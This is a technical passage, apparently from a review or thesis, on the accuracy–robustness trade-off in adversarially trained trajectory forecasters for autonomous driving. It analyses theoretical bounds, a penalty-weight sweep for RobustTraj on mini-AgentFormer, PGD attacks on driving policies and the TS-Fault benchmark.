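Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a bound in these terms. Let $R(f)$ be half the mean squared error of a forecaster $f$ on clean data, and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ the same quantity under the worst permitted perturbation. For a forecast of a single number,

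$$R(f) + R_\varepsilon(f) \ge \frac{1}{6}\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(X+\delta)-f(X)|^2,\;\; \mathbb{E}\,|Y-Y'|^2\Big\},$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent futures of the same history. The first term is large if the forecaster is steep. The second is large if the future is uncertain anyway, for example at a junction, and no defence can reduce it.

With shifts of 0.5 metres, the forecast from the last two positions moves by 12.5 metres, so the two risks must sum to at least $12.5^2/6 \approx 26$. The forecast from the line through the first and last positions moves by 4.5 metres, which lowers the bound to about 3.4. Bahmani concludes that robustness reduces accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. Forecasting seems to meet this condition, because a forecaster that is right for both cars in the midpoint example must change its output by at least $9\varepsilon$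 between the midpoint and one of the cars' histories.

A forecaster can reduce its average robust error further by moving all its forecasts towards a typical speed, but this makes its clean forecasts worse. As in the linear regression of Ribeiro and colleagues, the move reduces robust error only if real speeds vary less than the attacker can fake. Speeds vary less on a motorway than in a city, so a weaker attack would meet this condition there. Like the midpoint bound, Bahmani's result assumes a single output, so it does not limit a best-of-five score.

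The trade-off should also depend on the size of the attack. According to *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), the lowest achievable robust error is, up to constant factors, the ordinary error of learning from limited data plus a term that depends on the perturbation bound and the smoothness of the true function. When the bound is below a critical value, the attack does not change the order of the total error. For driving, the $9\varepsilon$ minimum equals mini-AgentFormer's clean final error of 4.41 metres when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5 metres. This comparison is rough, because one figure is for a single forecast and the other for the best of five, but it suggests that the bounds of 0.5 and 1 metre in the RobustTraj experiments are large enough for the attack to matter as much as ordinary forecasting error.

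Robot policies are closer to the case of separated classes, since a sticker on the table usually doesn't change the correct movement. This may be why retraining OpenVLA's encoder to resist patches lowered clean success by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

### The sweep over the penalty weight

Cao and colleagues trained models with five values of the penalty weight $\beta$. Their table of results does not name the model or the perturbation bound, but the errors for $\beta = 0.1$ match those of mini-AgentFormer at 0.5 metres, trained with the penalty but without the clean loss or the extra trajectories. The sweep therefore presumably used that version. The table adds the results without the penalty and with ordinary training:

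| Training | Clean ADE | Robust ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 |
| Adversarial, no penalty | 2.61 | 3.88 |
| Adversarial, $\beta = 0.01$ | 2.19 | 3.91 |
| Adversarial, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.29 | 3.76 |
| Adversarial, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.37 | 3.80 |
| Adversarial, $\beta = 1$ | 2.39 | 3.78 |
| Adversarial, $\beta = 10$ | 2.57 | 3.79 |

Among the models with a penalty, the clean error rises with each increase in $\beta$, by 17% in total. The robust error falls by 0.15 metres between $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ and then stays within 0.04 metres. Raising the weight above 0.1 therefore reduces clean accuracy without improving robustness. The choice between 0.01 and 0.1 is less clear, because the smaller weight gives a clean error 0.10 metres lower but a robust error 0.15 metres higher. Without repeated runs, either difference could be due to chance.

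Adding the penalty to adversarial training recovers 75% of the lost clean accuracy at $\beta = 0.01$, 57% at 0.1 and 7% at 10. Clean error is still higher than with ordinary training at every weight, by 7% at the smallest and 25% at the largest, but robust error is about 45% lower.

The sharpest change in the table is the 0.42-metre drop in clean error between no penalty and $\beta = 0.01$. A very small weight should give almost the same result as no penalty, so the clean error presumably falls somewhere between 0 and 0.01 and then starts to rise. The best weight for clean accuracy may be well below 0.01, and testing 0.001 and 0.0001 would show whether it is. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty helps only clean forecasts, since the robust error is no better than without it.

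In the TRADES experiments, by contrast, increasing the penalty weight improved robustness a lot. The penalty is TRADES's only source of robustness, because its prediction loss uses only clean images. RobustTraj already trains on attacked histories, so the penalty has less to add. A larger weight may also act partly by shrinking the features, which does not change the forecasts.

Network size may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with TRADES and raised the TRADES weight from 1 to 6. The estimated local Lipschitz constant fell from 9.7 to 2.9 in the smaller network and from 4.7 to 1.4 in the larger. The smaller network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% on clean images and from 96.6% to 93.7% under attack. The larger network's accuracy stayed at 99.6% on clean images and rose from 98.1% to 98.7% under attack. Mini-AgentFormer has a single transformer layer, so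 a sweep on the full AgentFormer might show a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

Repeating the sweep with the clean loss, which the final method includes, would also help. Including it may not fully prevent the drop in clean accuracy, since Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy even when the training batches also contained clean images. With little training data, however, they found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the attacked images acted as extra data.

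Mini-AgentFormer's clean error at the last position is 4.36 metres with the complete RobustTraj method, slightly below the 4.41 metres with ordinary training. The extra trajectories may explain the difference.

Even a small increase in clean error matters, because most histories are not attacked. At a bound of 0.5 metres, the complete method adds 0.09 metres to mini-AgentFormer's clean ADE and removes 3.17 metres from its robust ADE, so it lowers the average error only if attackers alter more than about 3% of histories. Deliberate attacks are presumably much rarer, so the case for the defence has to rest on how severe the accidents caused by attacks are, which average displacement error does not measure.

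### Does clean accuracy indicate robustness?

A low clean error says little about how a model behaves under attack. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* compared three driving policies at three junctions in Ingolstadt: a plain feedforward network, a transformer, and a feedforward network trained with a discriminator to imitate drivers. Each received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the car's next 20 positions. The policies ran on live data in a test vehicle but did not control it. All clean errors were below 0.09 metres. PGD, which could change each input number by 0.05, raised the error at the last position to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres:

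| Policy | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| Feedforward network with discriminator | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

The study concludes that policies with similar clean accuracy can differ markedly in robustness. This is true at individual junctions, but a different policy did best at each one, and the averages across junctions are nearly equal. The results therefore do not show that one design is more robust than another. They also cannot show a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, because the clean errors hardly differ.

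The attack also changes some inputs drastically, because it applies the same figure of 0.05 to every input in its raw units. A change of 0.05 metres per second in speed is negligible, but a change of 0.05 in lane curvature, if the unit is the usual 1/m, turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A car that follows this bend for 20 metres ends up about 9 metres to the side. Some of the measured error may therefore be a sensible response to false information about the road, and a defence that suppressed this response would make the policy worse at real bends.

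*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 general time-series forecasters on data with structural faults, not adversarial attacks, and ranked them by clean accuracy and by robustness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.54, so more accurate models tended to be less robust. iTransformer was the third most accurate model on clean data and the least robust. The three most robust models ranked 12th, 14th and 16th on clean data.

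Part of this relation may come from measuring robustness by the rise in error relative to the clean error. If a fault adds 1 to every model's error, a model with a clean error of 1 gets 100% worse and one with a clean error of 2 gets only 50% worse, although the first is still more accurate. *TS-Fault* reports that ranking the models by their error on faulty data gives a different order, with the large pretrained models last because of a few extreme failures. It also reports that clean accuracy does not predict robustness on that measure either.

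Comparisons between models also mix differences in design with differences in sensitivity. Measuring how much robustness reduces clean accuracy requires varying the defence within a single model, as the sweep over $\beta$ does, and repeating each run enough times to distinguish a real reduction from chance.
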